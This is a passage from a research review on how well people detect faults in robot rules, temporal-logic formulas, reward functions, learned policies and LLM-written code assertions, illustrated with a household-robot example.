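With three options, a score of 45% gives k = 0.175. Someone with the same k would score about 59% with two options. That would leave a gap of only six points, and the experiments differed in other ways that could easily produce one:

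| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Rules per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per rule | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Display | Formula, tree or English text | Formula with its operators written as words |
| Agent's task | Fetch a flag and bring it home | Reach a goal within 30 steps |
| Bonus for a correct answer | $0.67 | $2 |

The 2023 scoring was also stricter, because people had to give the right reason for rejecting a rule. If a participant answered "no plan can satisfy this" about a rule that allowed a loss, the answer counted as an error, even though the participant had noticed that something was wrong. The 45% therefore understates how often people recognised a faulty rule. The 2024 average, however, leaves out the people who gave up. Some of these differences favour one experiment and some the other, so the two averages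 don't show whether the second group was better at the task.

### How people misread formulas

Neither experiment shows exactly where people's reasoning goes wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) examined this more closely in *Little Tricky Logic*. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

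The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another, and the researchers used the answers to identify likely misconceptions. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. These are the error rates in the two translation tasks:

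| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading was much easier than writing, and the researchers did better than the students at both. But experienced people still got more than a quarter of the writing questions wrong, and the formulas were far shorter than the capture-the-flag rules.

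Many of the reading errors involved the word "until". For example, a rule might keep a muddy robot out of the kitchen until someone wipes its wheels. In ordinary English, the rule still holds if nobody ever wipes them and the robot stays out for good. In temporal logic, "x until y" also requires that y eventually happens, so the formula would be false if nobody ever wiped the wheels. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 showed signs of missing this requirement. Others believed that x must stop as soon as y happens, which would mean the robot had to enter the kitchen the moment its wheels were clean.

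The most common writing error was leaving out "always". A person who says "If you are holding a cup, stay away from the desk" means the rule to apply all day, but without an explicit "always", the corresponding formula applies only to the first moment. A robot that picks up the cup a second later can go near the desk, so the mistake creates an omission. In every round, every writing question received at least one answer with a missing "always". Nothing in the English sentence signals that the formula needs the word, because English speakers leave it out and still understand each other.

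Replacing symbols with words can cause new problems. The students in the second round used software that wrote the operator for "in the next state" as "after", and the everyday meaning of that word misled some of them. The researchers renamed it "next_state" the following year, which seemed to help.

Some students also read more into a formula than it contained. One formula described what must happen whenever a red light comes on, and eight answers said it made the light blink forever, although the formula is also true if the light never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and think students might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one example that satisfied the formula and one that broke it.

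### How strong is the bias towards approval?

The results of the 2023 experiment are not quite enough to establish a bias. A participant who can't understand the rules might answer "valid" half the time and otherwise pick one of the two "invalid" answers at random. This person would be right about 50% of the valid rules and only 25% of the invalid ones, without favoring "valid" or "invalid". Some of the gap that Siu and colleagues found could therefore come from the answer choices they offered.

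Their reanalysis of the data from Greenman and colleagues avoids this problem because participants could answer only yes or no when judging whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Across the 728 judgements, correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones in every comparison except one, which was for sequences that did *not* satisfy the formula in the round with 11 students. Such sequences also seemed harder for the 57 students. This is consistent with the capture-the-flag result, but a non-significant difference among 11 people is weak evidence.

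In the 2024 experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. This is some evidence against a strong bias toward approval, though the design may have masked one. Two of the three groups had to draw three paths to approve a rule but only one to reject it, and the extra work could have offset a natural preference for approving.

Other research makes the bias plausible. Siu and colleagues cite psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information and tend to avoid the effort. They also cite an older study of Z, another formal language, which found similar biases among trained computer scientists. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain and may depend a lot on what the reviewer has to do before answering. A mild preference for approval could be sensible at home if most of the robot's rules are sound, but it would still lead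 the owner to miss many of the few unsound ones.

### Inspecting requirements documents

Software engineers face a larger version of the same problem when they check a requirements document, which sets out what a program should do before anyone writes the program. In a typical inspection, several people read the document separately and then meet to pool the faults they found. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether the way people read the document affects how well they find faults.

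Forty-eight graduate students, in teams of three, reviewed specifications for control systems, such as a car's cruise control. Each document had an overview in English and detailed requirements in tables. Some reviewers had no particular method, some had a checklist of general questions, and others had a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of fault. One reviewer might look for inconsistent data types while another looked for missing or ambiguous functions.

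The detection rate in this experiment was the share of a document's known faults that people reported, not the share of faulty rules they rejected. Teams with scenarios had a higher detection rate than the other teams. Reviewers with scenarios were better at finding the faults they had been told to look for, and no worse at finding the rest. Reviewers with checklists did no better than those with no method.

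The researchers also counted the faults first found at the meeting and those that an individual had found but the team did not report. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the meetings did not improve the detection rate. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*) and found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result was specific to students.

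Two members of the original team ran the replication, so it was not fully independent. The documents were also much longer and more technical than a household rule. The result still fits well with the capture-the-flag experiments, where people probably needed to look for a particular kind of failure and often looked for a success instead. Telling the robot's owner to "check these rules carefully" would probably help very little. It might be better for one family member to look only for objects the rules leave out, and for another to look only for words with two possible meanings.

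### What people overlook in a list

Omissions are hard to find because there is nothing on the page to object to. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed how easily people overlook them. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

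People who saw the full tree assigned about 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had assigned another 39% to those three branches, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, although they must have known that ignitions fail.

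Two other results are relevant to how a list is laid out. Adding detail to the tree, either everywhere or in some branches, had only a small effect on people's estimates, but splitting one branch into two made the cause it represented seem more important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people fail to account for causes missing from a fault tree. People might not think of the missing causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment varied the credibility of the cover story and separately asked people to list causes and to sort them into categories. Failure to think of the missing causes was a broad source of error, and uncertainty about categories sometimes added to it.

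Now consider a list of prohibitions for the household robot:

- Do not carry cups past the computer desk.
- Do not carry glasses past the computer desk.
- Do not enter the study with a full cup.
- Do not do anything else that could cause damage.

The fault-tree results suggest that this list will look more complete than it is. Listing cups and glasses separately may make the desk seem especially well protected, although neither line covers the vase. Longer descriptions of each prohibition probably wouldn't help, because they would only add detail to cases already on the list. The last line resembles "all other problems", so the owner may assume that it has little left to cover, but it has to cover the vase, the soup bowl and the watering can.

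This also suggests an easy precaution. The owner could write down what the robot might damage before reading the list, and would then have some cases in mind that didn't come from it. Neither study tested this on prohibitions, and estimating how often cars break down is different from approving a rule. People might also do better if someone asked them directly what was missing. But the cars were familiar and the branches were in ordinary words, so difficult notation can't explain the result.

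### Errors in people's own rules

A rule's author should know better than an outside reviewer what the rule is for. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that this knowledge is often not enough, even for people who know the technology. They asked 30 people to write a reward function for a simple game. All had done research with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. More than half were PhD students.

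In the game, an agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only at one corner and only when it isn't thirsty, and the water is at another corner. On every step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. One correct reward function follows directly from the task, giving 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

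Each person had an hour and could train agents and watch how they scored. On average, they tried about four reward functions. Even so, 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best behaviour under their function was not the best way to play. When the food and water were at neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions worked, compared with only 47% when they were at opposite corners.

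One participant's faulty function looked like this:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

These rewards rank the states reasonably, since the best state gets the highest number and the worst gets the lowest, but the agent adds up its rewards over the whole game. If it stays by the water and keeps drinking, it collects 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it becomes thirsty. Once it is thirsty and hungry, it loses a point on every step back to the water. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

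Most participants (83%) chose numbers by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. The function is very easy to read, and each number looks sensible by itself, but people can see the error only by working out what the numbers imply together. Penalties can mislead in the same way. One penalty of 0.94 looked high but was too small to keep the robot away from the desk.

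The experiment is limited as evidence about inspection. The participants wrote reward functions, not prohibitions, and they had little reason to check every layout because the bonus went to the people whose agents performed best. Since the layout changed at random each time they trained an agent, some may never have seen the one where their function failed. Most owners likewise see their robot in only a few situations before they decide that its rules work.

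### What people leave unsaid

The box-packing study by Cuellar and colleagues shows which rules people tend to leave out when they describe their own behaviour. Its twelve rules fall into four groups of three. This table gives the share of the 35 participants who included each rule in their prose, the share who included it in formal notation, and the share whose arrangements allowed the algorithm to infer it:

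| Rules | Prose | Formal notation | Inferred from arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the colours, such as blue above red | 94% | 80–86% | 100% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 83% | 20% | 100% |
| Objects fit snugly into corners | 63% | 6–9% | 88–91% |
| Objects stay inside the box | 3% | 0–3% | 74–88% |

On average, people included 7.3 of the twelve rules in prose and 3.4 in formal notation, while the algorithm inferred 11.1. People may have included the fewest rules in formal notation because it was new to them and the rules about corners require long formulas.

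The last row is the most worrying for prohibitions. Almost nobody wrote that the objects should stay inside the box, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention. An owner may leave out "Do not put the cup on the keyboard" for the same reason, and a second reader who finds it just as obvious may not notice that it is missing.

More charitably, people may have left out the rule about staying inside the box because the researchers asked for patterns, and they saw staying inside as part of the task. Matching free prose to exact formulas also involves judgement, as Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge. And the last column measures regularities in what people did, which are not always intended. The algorithm keeps a rule if random placement would have had less than a 5% chance of satisfying it in every arrangement. The same test would keep the household robot's ban on crossing the rug, since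 random routes would hardly ever avoid the rug on forty trips in a row. The study is good evidence that people leave rules out of their descriptions, but weaker evidence that every rule an algorithm adds belongs there.

### Do these results apply to short prohibitions?

Results from puzzles about grid coordinates may not apply well to a sentence such as "Do not carry liquids past the computer desk." Hurley and colleagues made the puzzles difficult on purpose by expressing every rule in absolute grid positions. Otherwise, a rule could have told the agent to reach the goal and stay more than two squares from its enemies, which they considered trivial. Participants also had to decide whether a rule guaranteed success, whereas a prohibition only has to prevent certain harms.

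Other results support the objection. People who translated short formulas into English had an error rate of only 15–24%. Siu and colleagues also cite a study in which students on a course about the formal language Z were right 89% of the time about individual symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Accuracy depends on how much the reader has to work out, and owners know their homes far better than the participants knew the game. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 45% or 65% as the accuracy an owner could expect with plain household rules. Siu and colleagues themselves decline to apply their figures to real-world robots.

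But plain wording solves only part of the problem. People did no better with the English version of the capture-the-flag rules than with the formulas. Hurley and colleagues left out an English translation because earlier work had found that readers interpret such translations as they would everyday language, even when the task requires strict logic. People also overlooked what was missing in the fault trees, which were in ordinary language, and in the box-packing study, where participants chose their own words.

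The objection is therefore strongest for faults that are visible in the wording of a single rule. If the rule is "nothing may pass the desk", most owners would probably notice that it bans towels. The objection is much weaker for omissions, since a reader is no more likely to think of the vase when the sentence is short than when it is long. It is also weaker for long lists, where rules can conflict and the reader has to work out their combined effect, as with the four numbers in the reward function.

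None of these experiments planted faults in short, plain prohibitions and counted how many people found them, so the detection rate for such rules is unknown. The rate may also depend on what reviewers are asked. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several rules is valid, or showing examples of behaviour next to each rule, so that reviewers have something to compare it with.

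## Experiments on judging learned functions

The experiments that come closest to testing people on learned constraints used reward functions, policies or classifiers instead. They also measured different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Suppose the owner of the household robot looks at its table of learned weights, where carrying a cup over the rug has a penalty of 0.90:

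| Outcome | What the owner would say |
|---|---|
| Understanding | "It treats a cup on the rug as almost as bad as a cup near the desk." |
| Prediction | "It will take the cup the long way round." |
| Noticing | "I never minded the rug, so that penalty is wrong." |

The owner could make the first two remarks without making the third. When researchers tell people about a failure and ask for its cause, they are testing whether people understand the failure, not whether they would have noticed it.

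Even understanding and prediction are partly separate. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's, and tested them on people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind a larger set of scores, found two: agreement about the features and their weights, and agreement about how to act on a given reward function.

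A reward function is the closest substitute for a constraint, since a negative weight penalizes being near the laptop much as a cost function would. But it has no threshold, so nobody in these studies had to judge whether a limit was too strict or too loose. A policy is a more distant substitute because it shows a constraint's effects only in the situations that come up. A classifier or price model doesn't act, but checking one still means spotting wrong outputs among right ones.

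### Accepting or rejecting an update

The most direct evidence on whether people notice errors concerns policies. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected an agent and then judged whether the new version was better than the old one. The agent moved around a grid, earning 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. The participants knew these values, so they had a clear standard to judge by.

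In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and marked the moves it should have made differently. The system then chose, from a small bank of pre-trained policies, the one that best matched all the corrections so far. Each policy in the bank had learned from different preferences, so the new policy could easily be worse than the old one, and the researchers told participants this. The participant then compared the old and new policies side by side and kept one.

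For this comparison, one group saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and a third saw the board on which the two versions' scores differed most. A control group only read a notice that the agent had changed, and had no choice about the change. The analysis covered 280 people.

People who saw the most contrasting board rejected 72.7% of harmful updates, meaning those that lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards. People who saw the board they had corrected rejected 42.0%. The contrast group was also slightly better at accepting good updates, which suggests that it had become better at telling good updates from harmful ones, not just more suspicious.

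The 42.0% doesn't necessarily mean that people were careless. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average score. Some updates therefore helped on the board people saw but did harm on others, and anyone who approved one of these had read the demonstration correctly. Likewise, an owner who complains about the detour and then watches the same trip again may see the robot now cross the rug but never learn that the new version also carries soup past the desk.

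People didn't recognize which display helped them more. Average satisfaction was nearly the same with the corrected board (4.98) and the contrasting board (4.90). People who saw the corrected board agreed more strongly that the display helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

This method would be hard to use at home because the researchers relied on knowing the correct point values to find the most contrasting board. Software that already had such a precise description of the owner's wishes would not need a learned constraint. A substitute is to show situations in which the old and new versions of the robot act differently, as in earlier work by Amitai and Amir that Solomon and colleagues build on. This would miss any fault that both versions share, such as carrying the vase past the desk.

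The statistical tests also appear to treat every choice as independent, although each person made several, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. A gap of 30 percentage points is still large enough to take seriously.

### Watching a robot that has learned the wrong thing

An owner usually has only one version of the robot to look at. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues tested a similar situation in 2026 with a real robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm had learned a reward function from demonstrations that neglected one feature, either its distance from a laptop or its distance from a person.

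The researchers told 12 participants that the robot was "bad at this task" and reminded them of its four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid electronics and people. Each participant then tried to correct the robot with three more demonstrations per task. They did this under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its learned reward, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about.

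After watching the robot, people often misidentified the neglected feature, even though they knew something was wrong and had only four goals to choose from. This result concerns how well people locate a fault they already know exists. It is unusually relevant to omissions, because a reward function that neglects the laptop lets the robot do something it should avoid. But the evidence is indirect, since it comes from what participants said they had emphasised while teaching. Each condition had only 24 teaching tasks, and a single run by the robot may not have shown the fault clearly.

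The researchers also measured whether the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function. They scored the function's highest-ranked routes by the true reward, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best available routes.

| What happened before the new demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The participant watched the robot | −0.016 |
| The robot named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

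The changes are small, and the gain in the last row depended heavily on how the learning program weighted the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program used the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and the old ones for the rest. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the score by −0.017. When the weighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The experiment is good evidence that a program learns more from demonstrations when it can link them to a specific feature, but weaker evidence that the explanation made people better teachers.

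Naming one feature also made people's demonstrations vary more on the features the robot had not mentioned, probably because people paid less attention to those. If the household robot asked only about the laptop, the owner might become careless about keeping the cup upright.

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated routes. Another 12 people answered ten of these questions for each task, and the original demonstrations again neglected either the laptop or the person. The robot learned a better reward function when its starting estimate discarded what those demonstrations had implied about the neglected feature, and also when a message named the feature and asked people to focus on it. Combining the two changes helped more than the sum of their separate effects, and the message also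 made the questions easier to answer.

In this study, though, the researchers always correctly named the neglected feature. The result shows how well people can help repair a fault after someone else has found it, so it doesn't measure understanding, prediction or noticing. In the accompanying simulations, the robot had to identify the neglected features itself and sometimes flagged one that the demonstrations had taught well. It then discarded a correct weight and began with a worse reward function.

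Merker and colleagues used simulated routes partly because a real arm cannot safely make arbitrary movements, and an arm with a safety filter would make only acceptable ones. A similar filter on the household robot would protect the computer during a test, but it would also hide the behaviour from which the owner could see that the constraint was wrong.

### Explaining a failure that people already know about

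Other experiments begin after something has gone visibly wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), 70 people watched videos of an agent that failed to make coffee, or made it inefficiently, in a game with invented recipes. The ingredients included lava and milk straight from a cow, so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed the agent's surroundings, and participants had to work out how.

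Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 people, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. The other 33 did not get these pictures. People answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases about what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

| What the researchers had done | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
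|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The pictures greatly improved this kind of understanding, and people who had them took no longer and reported less mental effort. These results do not show that people can notice a bad policy, because participants knew from the start that the agent had failed and that someone had changed its surroundings.

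The first row is the most relevant to learned constraints. The agent did badly because it had come to depend on an object that had nothing to do with the recipe, much as the household program came to ban the rug because of the owner's habit. In the other scenarios, the agent had lost access to something it needed. The researchers had deliberately trained the agents to be this brittle. Even with the pictures, only 10 of 37 people found the cause in the first scenario. People with the pictures also gave higher trust ratings, although every agent they had watched had run into trouble.

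An earlier experiment found no such benefit. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) studied a simulated car that sometimes crashed on a motorway. Sixty people each looked at ten crashes with explanations. One group's explanations gave an alternative sequence of actions that would have prevented the crash, while the other group's only identified which actions could have been different. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change, and how.

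The first group identified the right action in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%. If each group had 30 people who each answered nine valid questions, that is a difference of one answer in 270. The first group corrected the failure in 17.03% of cases and the second in 18.5%. Yet people who had seen the alternative actions were significantly more confident that they understood the car, and rated their explanations as more useful and detailed. This would be worse for an owner than no effect, because a confident owner has less reason to check again.

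The two experiments tested understanding differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. In the coffee game, people had an explanation of the failure they were diagnosing. In the driving task, they had to learn something general from ten crashes and apply it to new ones. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex, because people had to connect a chain of actions to a crash. Their study also had no group without explanations, so both kinds of explanation may have helped equally or not at all.

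Both studies also require a failure that somebody can see. An over-restriction may produce one, as when the robot makes a strange detour around the rug and the owner asks why. An omission usually goes unnoticed, because the robot can carry the vase past the desk every day and nobody will ask for an explanation until it spills water.

### Choosing the faulty player

In 2021, Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactual pictures could help people find a fault that was hard to see in ordinary play. They trained a normal agent to play the video game Space Invaders, and another that could not see its own ship. The two agents earned nearly the same score.

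Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors and asked which one. The participants then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered again. Half of the participants saw generated pictures in which a small change to the game made the agent choose a different action. The other half saw the most similar real moment in which the agent had acted differently, taken from a library of 25 million moments.

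| Type of picture | Chose the faulty agent before | Chose the faulty agent after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% |
| Real moments from the game | 63% | 47% |

Guessing would give the right answer about half the time, so people had learned very little from the videos. Of those who saw the generated pictures, 60% also worked out what the agent couldn't see, compared with 17% of those who saw real moments. Guessing would give both right answers 12.5% of the time.

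The results for real moments are slightly less negative than Olson and colleagues' conclusion that no explanation is better than a bad one. The drop from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. The number of people who chose the wrong agent stayed at nine, while the number who said they couldn't tell rose from two to seven, so the pictures seem to have made people less sure without misleading more of them.

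This result also suggests that a more faithful display isn't always better. The real moments showed the game accurately, but they often differed from the original in many ways, and people couldn't tell which difference had mattered to the agent. The generated pictures had small flaws, and in a separate test people rated their realism at 4.00 out of 6 on average, against 4.97 for real images. But the generated pictures differed little from the original, and in those for the faulty agent the ship never moved, which was a strong clue to the fault.

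The experiment's conditions made a faulty agent easier to notice. Participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, so they only had to decide which looked worse. Nobody judged a pair of sound agents, so the study did not measure a false alarm rate. Participants also saw a chart that tallied their own earlier answers about what each agent paid attention to, and some said the chart had influenced them the most. The household owner would have no sound robot for comparison and would not be told that anything was wrong.

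The researchers also picked a fault that people couldn't find by watching. For instance, the researchers rejected an agent that was blind to half the screen because it obviously played in only the other half. The 57% therefore shouldn't count as evidence that videos are generally useless.

The kind of fault still matters. An agent that doesn't detect its own ship resembles a constraint that doesn't account for the water in a vase. A picture of the robot swapping its cup for a vase and then heading straight past the desk might quickly expose that omission, if someone thinks to include a vase.

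### A bug that eight people mentioned

One older study touches on all three outcomes. In 2019, Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. It earned points for destroying enemies and lost points for damaging friendly units. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars that divided the agent's expected future score into components, and a fourth saw both displays.

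To measure understanding, the researchers asked people at the end to describe how the agent made its decisions. People who had seen both displays did significantly better than people who had seen neither. When the researchers analyzed the two displays separately, the bars clearly helped, while the benefit of the maps was only marginally significant.

The results were different when people guessed, before each decision, what the agent would attack. For three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the enemy in the worst health" would have given the right answer. For two other decisions, where the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than random guessing. Nobody improved noticeably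 with practice.

The study also accidentally tested whether people would notice a bug, which the researchers call paranoia, in the agent's estimates. The bars often showed heavy expected losses from damage to friendly units even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still allowed for that. After training, it no longer acted at random and appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other choice, so its behaviour did not reveal the bug.

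Only eight people mentioned the bug, and all eight had seen the bars. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly 62 people saw the bars, so about one in eight of them reported the bug. Nobody had asked them to look for bugs, and some may have noticed it without writing it down. But most owners who open a display of their robot's learned constraint won't have a particular fault in mind either, so this figure may be more realistic than the 90% from Space Invaders.

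The bars showed a value function, the agent's estimate of its future rewards. The fault was an exaggerated penalty, which is fairly similar to an over-restriction. The numbers contained evidence that a video of the agent would not have shown, but most people who had them drew no conclusion from it.

### Showing the reward function directly

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features. As the number of features rose, people understood the function less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward was effective for both simple and complicated functions.

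Explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward information were associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which merge details into broader concepts, supported understanding better than every other type of explanation except direct information, and for complicated functions they were associated with a lower workload. Further experiments by Sanneman, which also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents carried them out, point to the same trade-off between complete information and workload. They also show that an abstraction has to suit the domain and the user.

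These experiments measure how well people understand a reward function, and the results should carry over fairly well to a linear cost function, since both are lists of features with weights. They don't measure whether people notice errors. Suppose participants see that a cup on the rug has a penalty of 0.90 and report that the robot strongly avoids the rug. That answer is correct even if nobody wanted the penalty, so it doesn't show whether participants would notice the mistake.

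The finding about abstractions needs particular care for the same reason. People may understand a merged feature such as "the front half of the room" more easily, but the merged feature hides the mistake about the rug.

### Seeing inside the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. They used a linear model that predicts the prices of New York apartments from either two features or eight. Some participants could see the features' weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The visible and hidden versions made identical predictions, so any difference between those groups came from the display.

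People who could see the small model's weights were better at predicting its prices, but no better at noticing when a price was wrong. The test included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high because it added a large fixed value for each bathroom. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates departed from the model's. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected for the mistake less than people who could not.

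The researchers suspect information overload. A person who is busy multiplying bathrooms by a weight may not notice that three bathrooms is a strange number for one bedroom. In the third experiment, where the difference nearly disappeared, people estimated each price before they saw the model's answer. That may have made them consider the apartment first, though the experiments differed in other ways. The measure is also imperfect, because someone could notice that a price looks odd and still defer to the model.

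The display resembles the household robot's table of weights, and the mistake resembles the vase example. In both cases, each weight can look sensible on its own while an unusual combination gives a bad result. This is another reason for the owner to think of awkward cases before looking at the table. The comparison is imperfect, because a price model is neither a constraint nor a reward function, and participants knew far less about New York property than most owners know about their living rooms.

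Another common way to justify a model's output is to show similar cases from its training data. Ford, Kenny and Keane tested this in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which reports two experiments with 349 people and a classifier that reads handwritten digits. When the classifier got a digit wrong, people who saw similar examples rated its answer as more correct than people who saw no examples did. The examples made the errors harder to notice, since an awkwardly written 4 looks more like a 9 next to badly written 9s.

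The same thing could easily happen with a constraint learned from demonstrations. If the owner asks why the robot avoids the rug, the robot could play back three recordings of the owner steering a cup the long way round. The recordings would be genuine and the real reason for the ban, but they would also make the ban look like something the owner had asked for, when it came only from the owner's habit.

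## Experiments on checking rules that a machine wrote or inferred

Many owners will rely on a machine to write their robot's rules. A language model might draft "Do not carry liquids past the computer desk" after a complaint about a wet keyboard, or a program might infer a rule from forty recorded trips. The owner then reads the rule as text, which can contain the machine's mistakes.

Software engineers have studied how people check rules that a machine wrote or inferred more closely than roboticists have. Their rules are assertions, statements that must be true at a certain point in a program. If an assertion is false, the program stops with an error, so an assertion about a function's output prohibits certain outputs. Language models now write many assertions, and other tools infer them from program runs.

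### Assertions from a language model

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. Each person saw ten short functions, each with a description of its purpose and an assertion about its output, and decided whether the assertion was correct. They had to assume that the function worked. The experiment used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion from an older OpenAI model.

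One of the functions reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. A language model wrote an assertion for it that requires two unequal numbers in the list to be that close whenever the answer is yes. If the list is 3, 3 and 10, the function rightly answers yes, but the assertion raises an error because the two close numbers are equal. The assertion also doesn't check "no" answers, so it would miss any that were wrong.

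In the experiment, an assertion counted as incorrect only if it raised an error for at least one right answer, which is an over-restriction. An assertion that let wrong answers through, which is an omission, could still count as correct.

People accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The detection rate H is therefore 0.490 and the false alarm rate F is 1 − 0.739 = 0.261, which gives

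sensitivity = z(0.490) − z(0.261) = −0.025 + 0.640 ≈ 0.6

and a threshold of about +0.33. Kaufman and colleagues don't report these two figures. They are calculated here from the aggregate rates, so they ignore differences between people and between functions. The sensitivity is about half that of the invented lenient reviewer, who caught half the faults and rejected only one sound rule in ten.

The positive threshold means that people leaned towards approval. With the same sensitivity but no such leaning, they would catch about 62% of the faulty assertions and wrongly reject about 38% of the sound ones, and their overall accuracy would barely change.

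Suppose reviewers this good checked 100 rules for the household robot, ten of them faulty. They would approve about 72, including five faulty ones. The share of faulty rules would fall from 10% to 7%, but the owner would lose about 23 sound rules.

People were about equally confident in their right and wrong verdicts, averaging about 4 out of 5 for both sound and faulty assertions. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict accuracy either. Response time was slightly more informative. People who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97 seconds. For sound assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. This fits the idea that people approve a rule once it looks plausible and need extra work to find a fault, though people who took longer may also have been more careful in other ways.

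### The same verdict on both versions

Kaufman and colleagues report separate results for five of the functions. Here they are as rejection rates:

| What the function does | Rejected the faulty assertion | Rejected the sound assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements that two lists share | 10% | 8% |
| Matches parentheses | 82% | 82% |
| Looks for numbers that are close together | 18% | 23% |
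| Checks three numbers, including whether they are integers | 75% | 18% |
| Chooses a number from a range | 60% | 39% |

In the first three rows, people rejected the sound assertion about as often as the faulty one, so their verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. Nearly everyone approved both versions for the shared elements, and most people rejected both for the parentheses. A general tendency to approve can't explain the parentheses result. People may have been reacting to how plausible the assertion looked, which had little to do with whether it was right.

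These functions are not typical, because the researchers chose them for having unusually large or small gaps between the two accuracy scores. Each version had only about 14 reviewers on average. But the rows show why accuracy on sound rules is a poor sign of skill. Reviewers approved the sound assertion about shared elements 92% of the time and the faulty one 90% of the time.

The researchers suggest that people may trust AI suggestions too readily. The experiment can't test this, since nobody reviewed assertions that they believed a person had written. The capture-the-flag participants also tended to approve faulty rules, even though those rules did not come from a language model.

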